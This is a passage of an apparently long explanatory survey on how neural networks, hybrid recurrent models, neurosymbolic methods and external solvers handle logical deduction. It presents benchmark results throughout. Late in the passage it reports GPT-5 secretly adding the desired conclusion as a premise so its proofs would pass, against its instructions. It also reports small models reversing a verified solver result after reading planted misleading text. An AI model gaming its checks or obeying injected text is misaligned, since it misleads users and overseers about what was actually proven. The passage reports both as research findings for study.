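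They also prove that, given enough blank filler tokens, a hybrid of fixed depth can solve every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of logical formulas. Barrington's theorem, described earlier, shows how to turn a formula into a list of rearrangements of five objects. The attention layers can do this translation, and the recurrent layers can then apply the rearrangements in order. Transformers without recurrent layers stay within TC0 even with filler tokens.

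A hybrid probably can't chain rules with several conditions in a single pass, because its computation is still highly parallel. For large rulebooks, it would need to write out its steps or run more layers, as a transformer does.

Small trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. With 128 bits to remember, the purely recurrent network retrieved the right one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The transformer retrieved bits almost perfectly but failed at long sequences of updates. The hybrid solved both tasks and the combined problem. Without the factor of 2, its accuracy dropped to 36% on 128 updates and to 57% on the combined problem.

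### A large comparison with an ordinary transformer

Most hybrid language models differ from ordinary ones in data, size and training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. The Allen Institute for AI designed Olmo Hybrid to allow a closer comparison with its earlier transformer, Olmo 3. Both have about seven billion weights and were trained on up to six trillion tokens. In Olmo Hybrid, three out of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet with the extended eigenvalue range. They replace attention layers that covered only a limited stretch of text. The remaining layers use full attention. The two models also differ in a few other small ways, so the comparison is not exact.

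Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens, and it predicted web text equally well with 35% fewer. On RULER, which tests whether models can find and use details in long texts, it scored 76.9 against Olmo 3's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower, 92.8 against 95.8. One attention layer in four seems to be enough to avoid most of the recall problem.

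The results for code and mathematics were less clear. After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than the comparison model on the main set of mathematics tests (27.0 to 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 to 19.6), where tracking variables should help most. After further training on selected data, it was slightly ahead on both. The models were level on two tests of code and mathematics that the developers had held back.

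Merrill and colleagues suggest that greater expressivity explains the faster learning. On their account, text contains many small computational tasks. When a network can't express one of these tasks, it has to approximate it with a large table of cases, which takes more examples to learn. A more expressive network therefore learns more from the same text.

One of their experiments casts doubt on this. They trained smaller hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues and measured how well each predicted the text of a set of benchmarks. At a billion weights, the version with negative eigenvalues scored 0.669 and the version without them 0.667, where lower is better. The transformer scored 0.682. So negative eigenvalues, which made such a difference to tracking swaps, had almost no effect on ordinary text. The hybrid's general advantage probably comes from something else in Gated DeltaNet.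 Nobody has ruled out that the version without negative eigenvalues can also express some problems that transformers can't, but even then the 49% saving would not be evidence of better logic.

### After training to reason

Merrill and colleagues then gave Olmo Hybrid much the same further training as Olmo 3. The first stage taught the models to write long chains of thought. Later stages taught them to answer without one and to prefer better answers. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

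| Test | Olmo 3, chain of thought | Olmo Hybrid, chain of thought | Olmo 3, final stage | Olmo Hybrid, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 55.1 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 65.5 | 18.8 | 22.0 |

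Once both models wrote chains of thought, the hybrid still led in knowledge but was slightly behind on most of the harder reasoning tests. On the logic puzzles, the test here closest to deduction, the recurrent layers brought no clear benefit at either stage. This may be partly because written steps already let a transformer track a state, which leaves less for the recurrent layers to add.

The comparison may also be unfair to the hybrid. Merrill and colleagues reused a training recipe that their institute had developed for Olmo 3, and they expect that data chosen for the hybrid would help. Olmo Hybrid's scores also dropped sharply unless they turned off two common software speedups. They suspect that one of these introduces tiny rounding differences, which build up as the layer repeatedly updates its state. Storing the state with more precision gave similar scores with that speedup left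 on.

This kind of error is a particular risk in long derivations. A swap moves the numbers in the state without correcting them, so an inaccuracy in one entry remains after every later swap.

### Which models use these layers

Hybrids are now common, especially among Chinese open models. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models from Alibaba's Qwen team use Gated DeltaNet. It also lists 2026 models from Moonshot, Z.ai, inclusionAI and Upstage that use Kimi Delta Attention, a variant in which each part of the state fades at its own rate. Developers have adopted such layers largely because they need fewer computing resources to process long texts. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all leave out the change that allows negative eigenvalues, so their recurrent layers can't make the exact swap shown above. Other hybrids,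 such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, use a version of Mamba, whose diagonal matrices can't mix the numbers in the state.

Siems and colleagues extended the ranges of both the fading factors and $\beta_t$ in Kimi Delta Attention, which lets one update rotate the state as well as reflect it. A single layer can then track the unbreakable group of 60 rearrangements (A₅), and three layers can track rearrangements of any number of objects. The extended version ran at 96–97% of the original's speed, so speed is probably not the reason developers leave the change out. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, it did about as well as the original at language modelling, so developers who look only at general benchmarks would have little reason to choose it.

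## Building logical rules into the network and its training

Loops and recurrent layers give a network more steps or a better memory, but the network still has to learn the rules during training. *Neurosymbolic* systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules of inference. *Integrative* systems use the rules within the model's own learning or inference. If a plant manual contains the rule that the alarm sounds whenever the tank overheats, a developer can use that rule directly in training instead of relying on the network to learn it from examples.

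### Kautz's classification

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six ways of combining neural and symbolic parts:

- Symbolic Neuro symbolic: a network takes in words and produces words, as GPT-3 does.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible moves and uses networks to evaluate positions.
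- Neuro | Symbolic: a network turns images or other raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them.
- Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: a symbolic program, such as algebra software, produces training examples for a network.
- $\text{Neuro}_{\text{Symbolic}}$: rules determine how the network is built or trained.
- Neuro[Symbolic]: symbolic reasoning takes place inside the network.

Integrative methods mostly belong to the last two groups, but the boundaries are loose. By the broadest definition, every language model is neurosymbolic because its inputs and outputs are words. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a method as neurosymbolic only if symbols with a well-defined meaning are used directly in learning or inference.

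### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended a logic programming language so that a neural network can supply the probabilities of some facts. In its best-known example, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The network reads the digits, and a person supplies the rule that if the first image shows $a$ and the second shows $b$, the sum is $a + b$.

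Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and otherwise takes it for an 8. It gives the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and otherwise takes it for a 6. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination:

| | Second image is 5 (0.8) | Second image is 6 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First image is 3 (0.9) | Sum 8, probability 0.72 | Sum 9, probability 0.18 |
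| First image is 8 (0.1) | Sum 13, probability 0.08 | Sum 14, probability 0.02 |

If several combinations gave the same sum, the program would add their probabilities.

The training data give only the correct sums and never the digits. Suppose the correct sum here is 9. Only a 3 and a 6 can produce it, so the network was probably right about the first image and wrong about the second. Training makes this correction automatically. If $s_k$ is the network's score for digit $k$ in one of the images, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, then

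$$\frac{\partial \log P(\text{sum})}{\partial s_k} = P(k \mid \text{sum}) - P(k).$$

Given the sum, the probability of a 6 in the second image rises from 0.2 to 1, a difference of 0.8. The probability of a 3 in the first image rises from 0.9 to 1, a difference of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the score for 6 up eight times as strongly as the score for 3. Sums of 0 and 18 are especially informative for a network that can't yet read digits, because 0 can only come from two zeros and 18 only from two nines.

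After training on single digits, the system could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. It was somewhat less accurate on these because it had more digits to misread. In another task, a programmer supplied a standard sorting method and the network learned only when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Many transformers lack this length generalization, but here the programmer wrote the part that handles length.

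### Truth as a matter of degree

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, take a different approach, in which every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Networks supply the degrees for basic statements such as "this image is a 3", and smooth formulas combine them. "A and B", for example, gets the product of the two degrees. For a rule about all objects, with degrees $u_1, \dots, u_n$, they use

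$$1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where a larger $p$ gives exceptions more weight. Training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible overall. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this as relaxing logical constraints into a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

Suppose a rule holds completely for 99 pumps and fails completely for one. In ordinary logic the rule is false. With $p = 2$, its degree of truth is $1 - \sqrt{1/100} = 0.9$.

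This tolerance is useful when the rules are only roughly right. One of Badreddine and colleagues' examples includes the rule "smoking causes cancer" but also a smoker who doesn't have cancer. In ordinary logic, these statements can't all be true at once, but their system reaches a compromise by partly ignoring the rules that fit worst. The same tolerance is a defect in deduction, where a single exception refutes a general claim.

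Degrees of truth also behave differently from probabilities. If A has a degree of 0.8, "A and A" has a degree of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, although it is logically equivalent to A. Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can therefore change what the network learns.

On the digit task, the two methods did about equally well. Badreddine and colleagues compared them with an ordinary network that had to learn the sums directly from pairs of images, with these accuracies in per cent:

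| Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.6 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.1 | 87.2 | 88.2 |

Two-digit numbers have 199 possible sums, so with 1,500 examples the ordinary network had fewer than eight examples of each sum on average. The other systems only had to learn to recognize ten digits. The figures for Logic Tensor Networks and the ordinary network slightly overstate their performance, because they average the best ten of 15 runs. Training got stuck at the start in about one run in five.

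### A penalty for breaking a rule

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule only in training but preserves its exact meaning. The *semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs would satisfy the rule if each were drawn independently at random with its predicted probability. Suppose a network gives "the pump is running" a probability of 0.9 and "the pump is stopped" a probability of 0.3, and the rule is that exactly one is true. The probability of satisfying the rule is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.66 \approx 0.42$. Logically equivalent rules always give the same loss.

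The researchers tested this on a small grid with some of its links removed. The network had to mark the links on a shortest path between two points, and the rule required the marked links to form a path between those points.

| | Outputs that obey the rule | Completely correct paths | Individual links correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| With semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |

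The penalty made valid paths ten times as common, but 30% of the outputs still broke the rule. When a network ranked people's preferences for types of sushi, 45% of its outputs were not valid rankings even with the penalty.

### Which rules still hold at run time

Of these three methods, only DeepProbLog guarantees that the rule applies at run time, because its logic program runs on every query. The guarantee covers the addition but not the reading of the digits, so if the network assigns all its probability to 8 when shown a 3, the program will add 8.

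Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks influence the weights during training, but the trained network can still break a rule. High satisfaction in a trained Logic Tensor Network also doesn't establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, because the network represents only one circumstance in which the premises are more or less true. Badreddine and colleagues therefore also propose searching for a counterexample. Searching by gradually adjusting the weights can miss a counterexample, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the conclusion follows.

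A network can guarantee very simple rules by design. Xu and colleagues point out that softmax already enforces the rule that an object belongs to exactly one class, because its outputs add up to 1. Most rules in a plant manual have no comparable layer to enforce them.

### The cost of exact probabilities

DeepProbLog and semantic loss both must compute the total probability of all the cases that satisfy a formula, a task called *weighted model counting*. Two ten-digit numbers have $10^{20}$ possible readings, too many to list. For addition, a program can work column by column and keep track of only the carry, but many formulas have no such shortcut.

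No efficient method is likely to work for all formulas. If every basic statement has a probability of ½, the probability that a formula is true is zero exactly when no combination of truth values makes it true. A method that could compute such probabilities quickly could therefore solve Boolean satisfiability quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

Both systems reduce the computation needed by compiling each formula into a circuit that multiplies and adds probabilities. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some rules the circuit is enormous. Logic Tensor Networks avoid this computation by combining degrees of truth directly, but this doesn't preserve the exact meaning of the rules.

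### Someone has to supply the rules

The digit task needs only one line of well-known arithmetic. Chen (2025) argues in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* that most integrative systems need a complete list of rules for each task before training, which is not feasible for the hundreds of topics a language model covers.

Some methods learn rules or parts of rules. DeepProbLog can fill gaps in a program, as in the sorting task, and other systems learn whole rules from noisy examples. But learned rules can be wrong, so reasoning that uses them may still be unreliable.

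The objection is weaker than it looks for deduction from a stated text, because a manual already contains the rules about pumps and tanks, and the rules of inference are few and the same for every subject. The system still lacks a reliable way to turn the manual's sentences into formulas. A developer could do that by hand for one plant, but a general assistant would have to do it for any text a user provides.

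### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even with correct rules and clean data, a network can satisfy the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to their terms. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a *reasoning shortcut*. Suppose the training data for an addition task contain only two kinds of pair, a 4 with a 5 (sum 9) and a 3 with a 2 (sum 5). A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets all the training sums right, but given a 4 and a 3, it answers 8 instead of 7.

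The cause is a symmetry. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a similar example in which two digits must add up to 3, so the network can swap 1 and 2 without breaking any constraint. More varied data remove the problem for digits. If the network gives all 4s the same label, a pair of 4s with the sum 8 rules out every label except 4.

More training data don't always stop a network from confusing the conditions in a rule. Suppose the rule is "if the pump has failed or the valve is shut, stop the plant", and the training labels record only whether to stop. Either condition stops the plant, so the network could mistake each for the other in every example and still give the right answer. The mistake would appear when someone reused the network with another rule, such as "if the pump has failed, send a mechanic". If only the valve were shut,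 the network would report a failed pump, and the conclusion to send a mechanic would follow validly from that false premise.

The problem arises because training data contain only the final answers, so the obvious remedy is to label some of the intermediate concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes tying each concept to prototypes. Both remedies add work for people, which reduces the saving in labelled data that made these methods attractive.

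### A comparison with separate solvers

Chen compared the integrative approach with the *hybrid* approach, in which a symbolic solver works outside the network. The integrative system was a network of logic gates, with two inputs $a$ and $b$ for each gate. During training, each gate computes

$$c = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 ab + w_4),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the system rounds each gate to whichever of the 16 possible two-input logic gates it most resembles. The finished network is an exact Boolean circuit, but nothing guarantees that it is the right one.

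A single gate learned all 16 functions, taking 64 training steps on average, compared with 163 for an earlier design. In classifying breast cancer cases, the full network scored 78.6%, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary small network. On census records, the two scored 84.8% and 84.9%. The breast cancer data cover only 286 cases, so the gap there is a handful of patients, and neither task tests deduction.

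The hybrid system used Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, to write premises for yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. A second model translated the premises for a solver. The system got 54.5% right, not much better than guessing, while Llama 2 with an ordinary chain of thought got 60.6%. Chen attributes the gap mainly to translations that the solver could read but that misstated the premises.

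Chen concludes that the hybrid approach is more promising because it keeps a language model's knowledge and makes the reasoning easier to follow. The integrative network for breast cancer had 640 gates, too many for a person to follow. But the two systems had no test in common, so their results can't be used to rank them. The claim that integrative systems must give up a language model's abilities is based on the gate network, which replaces the transformer entirely. But DeepProbLog, which Chen also places in the integrative group, can work with any network that outputs probabilities.

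A more basic problem is that integrative systems had not yet scaled to ordinary text in 2025, according to Chen, and there seems to be no 2026 result showing that rules built into a large language model make it better at deduction. Recent applications are narrower. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), for example, deals with business processes such as loan applications. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports that a neurosymbolic robotics system succeeded in 95% of attempts at a task with three blocks, against 34% for the best model that maps images and instructions directly to movements. It also succeeded in 78% of attempts with four blocks, a version it was not trained on, while the purely neural models failed. Marcus calls the system a hybrid, so the result doesn't show that building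 rules into a network's weights would help.

### Belle and Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that combining networks with symbols is the most promising route to reliable reasoning, and perhaps the only one. Marcus is the cognitive scientist whose argument about variables came up earlier. In outline, their argument is:

1. Purely neural models are weak at structured reasoning, need a lot of data, don't easily absorb expert knowledge, are hard to explain, can't guarantee that their outputs obey constraints, and do badly when conditions differ from those in training.
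2. Larger models and more data will not remove these weaknesses.
3. Symbolic components provide what is missing.
4. Systems that combine the two already work, such as AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's programs for olympiad mathematics.
5. So neurosymbolic systems are the most promising way forward.

The first premise is strongest when outputs must be guaranteed to follow the rules. A network that gives every output some probability can produce a forbidden one, as the invalid paths in Xu and colleagues' experiment illustrate. The premise is weaker for structured reasoning, since trained transformers can learn abstract roles and apply them to new tokens.

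For the second premise, Belle and Marcus rely partly on Apple's Tower of Hanoi study, which tested models from early 2025. They also argue that logic depends on substitution, symmetry and transitivity, so a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". But Zheng and colleagues' chains of equalities depend on symmetry and transitivity, and the best models with written reasoning rarely got them wrong. A separate solver is unavoidable only for someone who can't accept the remaining errors or needs a guarantee of correctness.

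The third premise is true of only some symbolic components. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks may disobey rules used in training and may learn unintended properties. They also describe neurosymbolic AI as probably necessary but not sufficient.

The main successes Belle and Marcus cite support only part of their conclusion. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and AlphaProof searches for proofs in the proof assistant Lean, so both keep the exact reasoning outside the network. They are good evidence for a separate symbolic component but little evidence about whether fuzzy rules or training penalties help. Belle and Marcus also count code interpreters as neurosymbolic, a definition so broad that almost any successful future system would confirm their prediction.

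### The reply from scale

The main reply draws on the history of AI. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. He said this helped at first, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually overtook those programs.

Some of the results above fit this pattern. With 100 labelled photographs of clothing, semantic loss raised a network's accuracy from 69% to 87%. With all the labels, the network scored about 90% with or without semantic loss. In the digit task, Logic Tensor Networks' lead over the ordinary network shrank from 23 percentage points to two as the data increased tenfold. On two-digit numbers, however, the lead was still 48 points with 15,000 examples. Current language models can read and add two handwritten numbers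 without anyone writing a rule for the task, although they learned from vastly more data.

History can't settle the question of guarantees, because a better record of right answers doesn't provide one. General methods and symbolic methods also aren't opposites. Sutton's general methods are learning *and search*, and AlphaGo, which combines them, is a standard example in Kautz's classification of neuro-symbolic systems. Programs that used more computing power tended to overtake those built on people's knowledge of good moves, but AlphaGo's programmers still supplied the rules of Go. By analogy, the reply counts most against hand-written knowledge about each subject, and much less against a program that contains only the rules of inference and takes its premises from the text.

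## Translating the problem for a symbolic solver

A program that contains only rules of inference needs its premises in a formal language. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to translate premises into such a language for a separate solver.

### From text to answer

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established this approach. A typical system works in four stages:

1. A language model translates the text into a formal language, a task known as *autoformalization*.
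2. A solver derives the answer.
3. If the solver can't run the translation, the software sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.
4. The model reports the result in ordinary language.

In Prolog, a programming language built on if-then rules, the technician's report and the plant manual's two rules become:

```
fails(pump).
overheats(tank) :- fails(pump).
sounds(alarm) :- overheats(tank).
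```

The symbol `:-` means "if". To determine whether `sounds(alarm)` is true, Prolog works backwards. The alarm sounds if the tank overheats, the tank overheats if the pump fails, and the pump has failed, so the answer is yes. Each step would be just as exact with 2,000 rules instead of two.

Z3, a solver from Microsoft, looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints. To test the conclusion that the alarm sounds, a program can give Z3 the premises together with "the alarm does not sound". These statements cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows. Prover9 searches for proofs in first-order logic, which covers statements that use "every" and "some".

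These solvers can give different answers to the same question. Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so it would answer no if asked whether the backup pump has failed. Prover9 would find no proof either way, which leaves the question open. A translation therefore has to fit how the solver handles missing information, as well as the meaning of the text.

### Valid steps from a wrong translation

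Suppose a club's rules state that only members may vote, and Dana is a member. The rule means that everyone who may vote is a member:

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{mayVote}(x) \rightarrow \text{member}(x).$$

It doesn't follow that Dana may vote, since the club might also require members to have paid their fees. But if the model writes the rule the other way round, as $\text{member}(x) \rightarrow \text{mayVote}(x)$, the solver derives that Dana may vote. If the club does require payment and Dana hasn't paid, that conclusion is false, even though the solver's only step is valid. A sound solver guarantees only that its answer follows from the formulas, which may mistranslate the text.

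*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists this reversal among translation errors. A model can also confuse "and" with "if" or "some" with "every", leave out a premise, or add one that isn't in the text. If its formulas contradict one another, a classical prover can derive any conclusion from them.

Error messages don't help with such mistakes, because a reversed rule runs just as a correct one does. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations ran and how often those that ran gave the right answer, using GPT-4o on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from the American law school admission test. With one translation per question and no repairs, 88% of the translations ran, but only 41% of those gave the right answer. After up to two rounds of repair, 97% ran and 47% of those were right. A third round barely changed how many ran,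 and overall accuracy fell back to 37%.

### Which problems suit a solver

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared solvers with ordinary chains of thought on several kinds of problem. ZebraLogic puzzles describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, pet, favourite drink and so on, and the solver has to work out from clues who lives where. With five houses and five features there are $(5!)^5$, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. EntailmentBank asks whether a statement follows from facts in ordinary English, many of them about science. GSM-Hard consists of school word problems with very large numbers. GPT-4o's accuracies, in per cent, were:

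| Method | ZebraLogic, all | ZebraLogic, hard | GSM-Hard | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 28.2 | 8.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Prolog, no worked example | 28.9 | 15.0 | 71.3 | 27.4 |
| Prolog, one worked example | 58.8 | 44.0 | 78.0 | – |
| Python, no worked example | 38.1 | 26.5 | 75.7 | – |
| Python, one worked example | 71.7 | 62.1 | 72.6 | – |

The Python programs used libraries that solve constraints and equations. The worked example showed the model how to turn each sentence of a problem into a line of code that states a condition, and leave the solving to the library. Without an example, GPT-4o tended to write its own procedure and skip steps.

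The best result on the puzzles, 71.7%, is about two and a half times the score for chain of thought, but on EntailmentBank, Prolog cut accuracy from 81.8% to 27.4%. The difference is partly due to the prompts. The EntailmentBank test gave no worked example, and without one, Prolog hardly helped on the puzzles either. But EntailmentBank is also likely to be hard for a solver because its arguments rely on common knowledge that the text leaves out. If a manual states that the alarm sounds when the tank "overheats", and a technician writes that the tank is "far too hot", a person sees the connection, but a solver treats the two phrases as unrelated symbols until someone adds a rule that links them.

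He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem leaves little unstated but has many possible solutions to search through. Timetables, seating plans and configuration rules are examples. A solver can try a value, find a contradiction and go back as often as necessary, whereas GPT-4o mostly tried to deduce each value directly. Solvers also suit exact arithmetic with large numbers. On GSM8K, the original word problems with ordinary numbers, chain of thought scored 94.6%, against 87.7% for Python without an example. Those problems take only a few easy steps, and the difficulty is in understanding the story.

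The solver's advantage had limits even on the puzzles. GPT-4o with Python solved every puzzle with two houses and two features, 75% of those with four of each and 12.5% of those with six. Larger puzzles have more clues, which give the model more chances to mistranslate one. The Prolog programs failed more abruptly. With five houses, they solved 75% of puzzles with three features and none with four. That looks more like a timeout than a mistranslation, since a simple search can take far too long even when every clue is translated correctly.

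GPT-4o dates from 2024 and writes only short chains of thought, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. After being trained to write long chains of thought, the much smaller Olmo 3 scored about twice as high on puzzles of this kind as GPT-4o did without a solver.

### Filtering out bad translations

Ni and colleagues' method, Draft-and-Prune, tries to catch translations that run but have the wrong meaning. The model drafts up to 20 plans for translating a question, each listing the objects, their possible values and the constraints, and turns each plan into a program. An exam question has exactly one right option, so the software discards any program that accepts no option or more than one. It then chooses the option that the most remaining programs accept.

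With GPT-4, the vote was right on 45% of the AR-LSAT questions when it included every program that ran, and on 78% when the software first discarded the ill-defined programs. Extra translations helped little without this filter. The method uses a lot of computation, about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o, but computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Twenty ordinary chains of thought used about 40,000 tokens, and their vote was right only 38% of the time, hardly better than a vote among five.

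The filter works only when exactly one option is known to be correct, which is rare outside exams. It also wouldn't catch the reversed voting rule if that rule happened to single out one option. The software had discarded every program for 19 of 51 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the system could at least have reported that it had no answer to those. For the other 32, it gave a wrong answer that had passed the filter.

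Ni and colleagues also tested newer models, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Chain of thought | Draft-and-Prune with solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 78.0 |
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 |

The solver's advantage shrinks as the model improves, and for Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, it disappears. However, this test can't rank the best systems. Ni and colleagues found that, of its 230 questions, eight had wrong answers in the official key and one didn't match its text, so a system that reasoned perfectly would score only about 96%. Kimi-K2.5 had reached that score with or without a solver.

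Two other recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, fit the pattern less well, because with them Draft-and-Prune clearly beat a vote among the same number of written chains of reasoning. The main experiments limited each output to 2,048 tokens. If that limit also applied to these models, it would have put written reasoning at a disadvantage.

The case for using a solver to get a high average score is much weaker than it was in 2024, at least on problems as short as exam questions. A solver still offers a record of formulas that a person can inspect, and certainty about every step after the translation.

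### Whether models bend the translation to reach an answer

A model that controls the translation could also cheat by adding the desired conclusion to the premises, which would make the proof valid but trivial. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in English. The models had to write the premises, the conclusion and a proof in the proof assistant Lean. When they were free to choose their answer, 94–98% of their "true" or "false" answers were right, but in many other cases they answered "uncertain".

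The researchers then pressured the models by asking them to prove the conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of these proofs can exist. The models usually reported failure when asked for the wrong one, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. In FOLIO, the larger of the two problem sets, most cases where both proofs succeeded came from problems whose own premises contradicted each other.

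Across these tests, the models proved 124 answers that the benchmarks counted as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, found the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't lead to a wrong answer unless the premises contradict each other, so each of those 95 cases must involve contradictory premises, a wrong benchmark answer, or a translation error that the judge missed. There were both wrong benchmark answers and missed errors. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated a design "by" Max as a design that Max adores, and the judge didn't notice.

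Requiring a model to finalize its translation before attempting a proof made it less honest. GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage in 107 of 909 attempts, although its instructions forbade this, and most often it added the conclusion itself. It tended to add premises after an honest attempt had failed. Software can easily prevent this kind of cheating by comparing the premises from the two stages, or by accepting only the proof from the model and supplying the premises itself.

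DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its premises later, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 treated Tokyo and the Olympics as separate and couldn't connect them. It added the conclusion as a premise, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, and answered "true", the benchmark's answer. In its chain of thought, it noted that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Kim and colleagues count the translation as unfaithful, yet most people would probably read the sentence the same way. Sentences in ordinary language often have no single correct formula, which makes translations hard to verify automatically.

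### Reporting the result

The last stage, reporting the solver's result, is the easiest, but it can still go wrong. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five small open models a verified solver result to report. The models almost always reported it correctly unless someone had planted misleading text in the material they read. With such text present, they gave the opposite conclusion 61% of the time, sometimes while also quoting the solver's result correctly. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 14%. For a yes-or-no question, ordinary software can avoid the problem by displaying the solver's answer without involving the model.

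### Choosing when to use a solver

A general assistant also has to recognise which questions suit a solver. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router that makes this choice before any language model runs. The router replaces each word or symbol in a question with its type, such as number, operator or rule word, and reads up to 15 of these types with small finite-state machines. It sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to exact programs, and word problems to Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, running on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer.

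The system answered 98.3% of 100 test questions correctly, averaged over three runs. The same model got 58.7% when it had the same solvers available but had to decide for itself when and how to call them. These two figures exaggerate the effect of the router, because the 98.3% comes from a version that could write up to 512 tokens on each word problem. With a limit of 30 tokens, which Sadhu and colleagues treat as the fair comparison, the router scored 78.0%. The difference on the other questions is more informative:

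| Type of question | Router | Model that calls the solvers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 95% |
| Algebra | 100% | 76% |
| Logic | 100% | 59% |
| Word problems, 30-token limit for the router | 12% | 5% |

The model often wrote faulty calls to the algebra solver and frequently failed to call the logic engine at all. So access to a solver doesn't ensure that a model will use it, at least when the model is this small.

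The router's task was easy, however, because each type of question came from a different data set with its own style. A few hand-written rules also sorted every question correctly. The logic questions used such regular sentences that an ordinary program could translate them, which avoided the main source of error in solver pipelines. A question that a plant operator typed in a hurry would be much harder to sort and translate.

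Larger models can choose between solvers quite well. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick one of four solvers for each problem in a mixed set. It picked the intended solver 98% of the time and got 92.1% of the answers right, compared with 65.1% using chain of thought alone. The exception was FOLIO, whose sentences are harder to translate into first-order logic. The solver version scored 69.1% there, while GPT-4o scored 76.0% when it answered directly with only a hint about the type of problem.

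Choosing a solver and translating a problem for it are different skills. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the right solver 97.7% of the time but got only 12.6% of the answers right with solvers, compared with 60.8% using chain of thought. Training on GPT-4o's translations raised the solver score to 50.1%, still below the chain-of-thought score.

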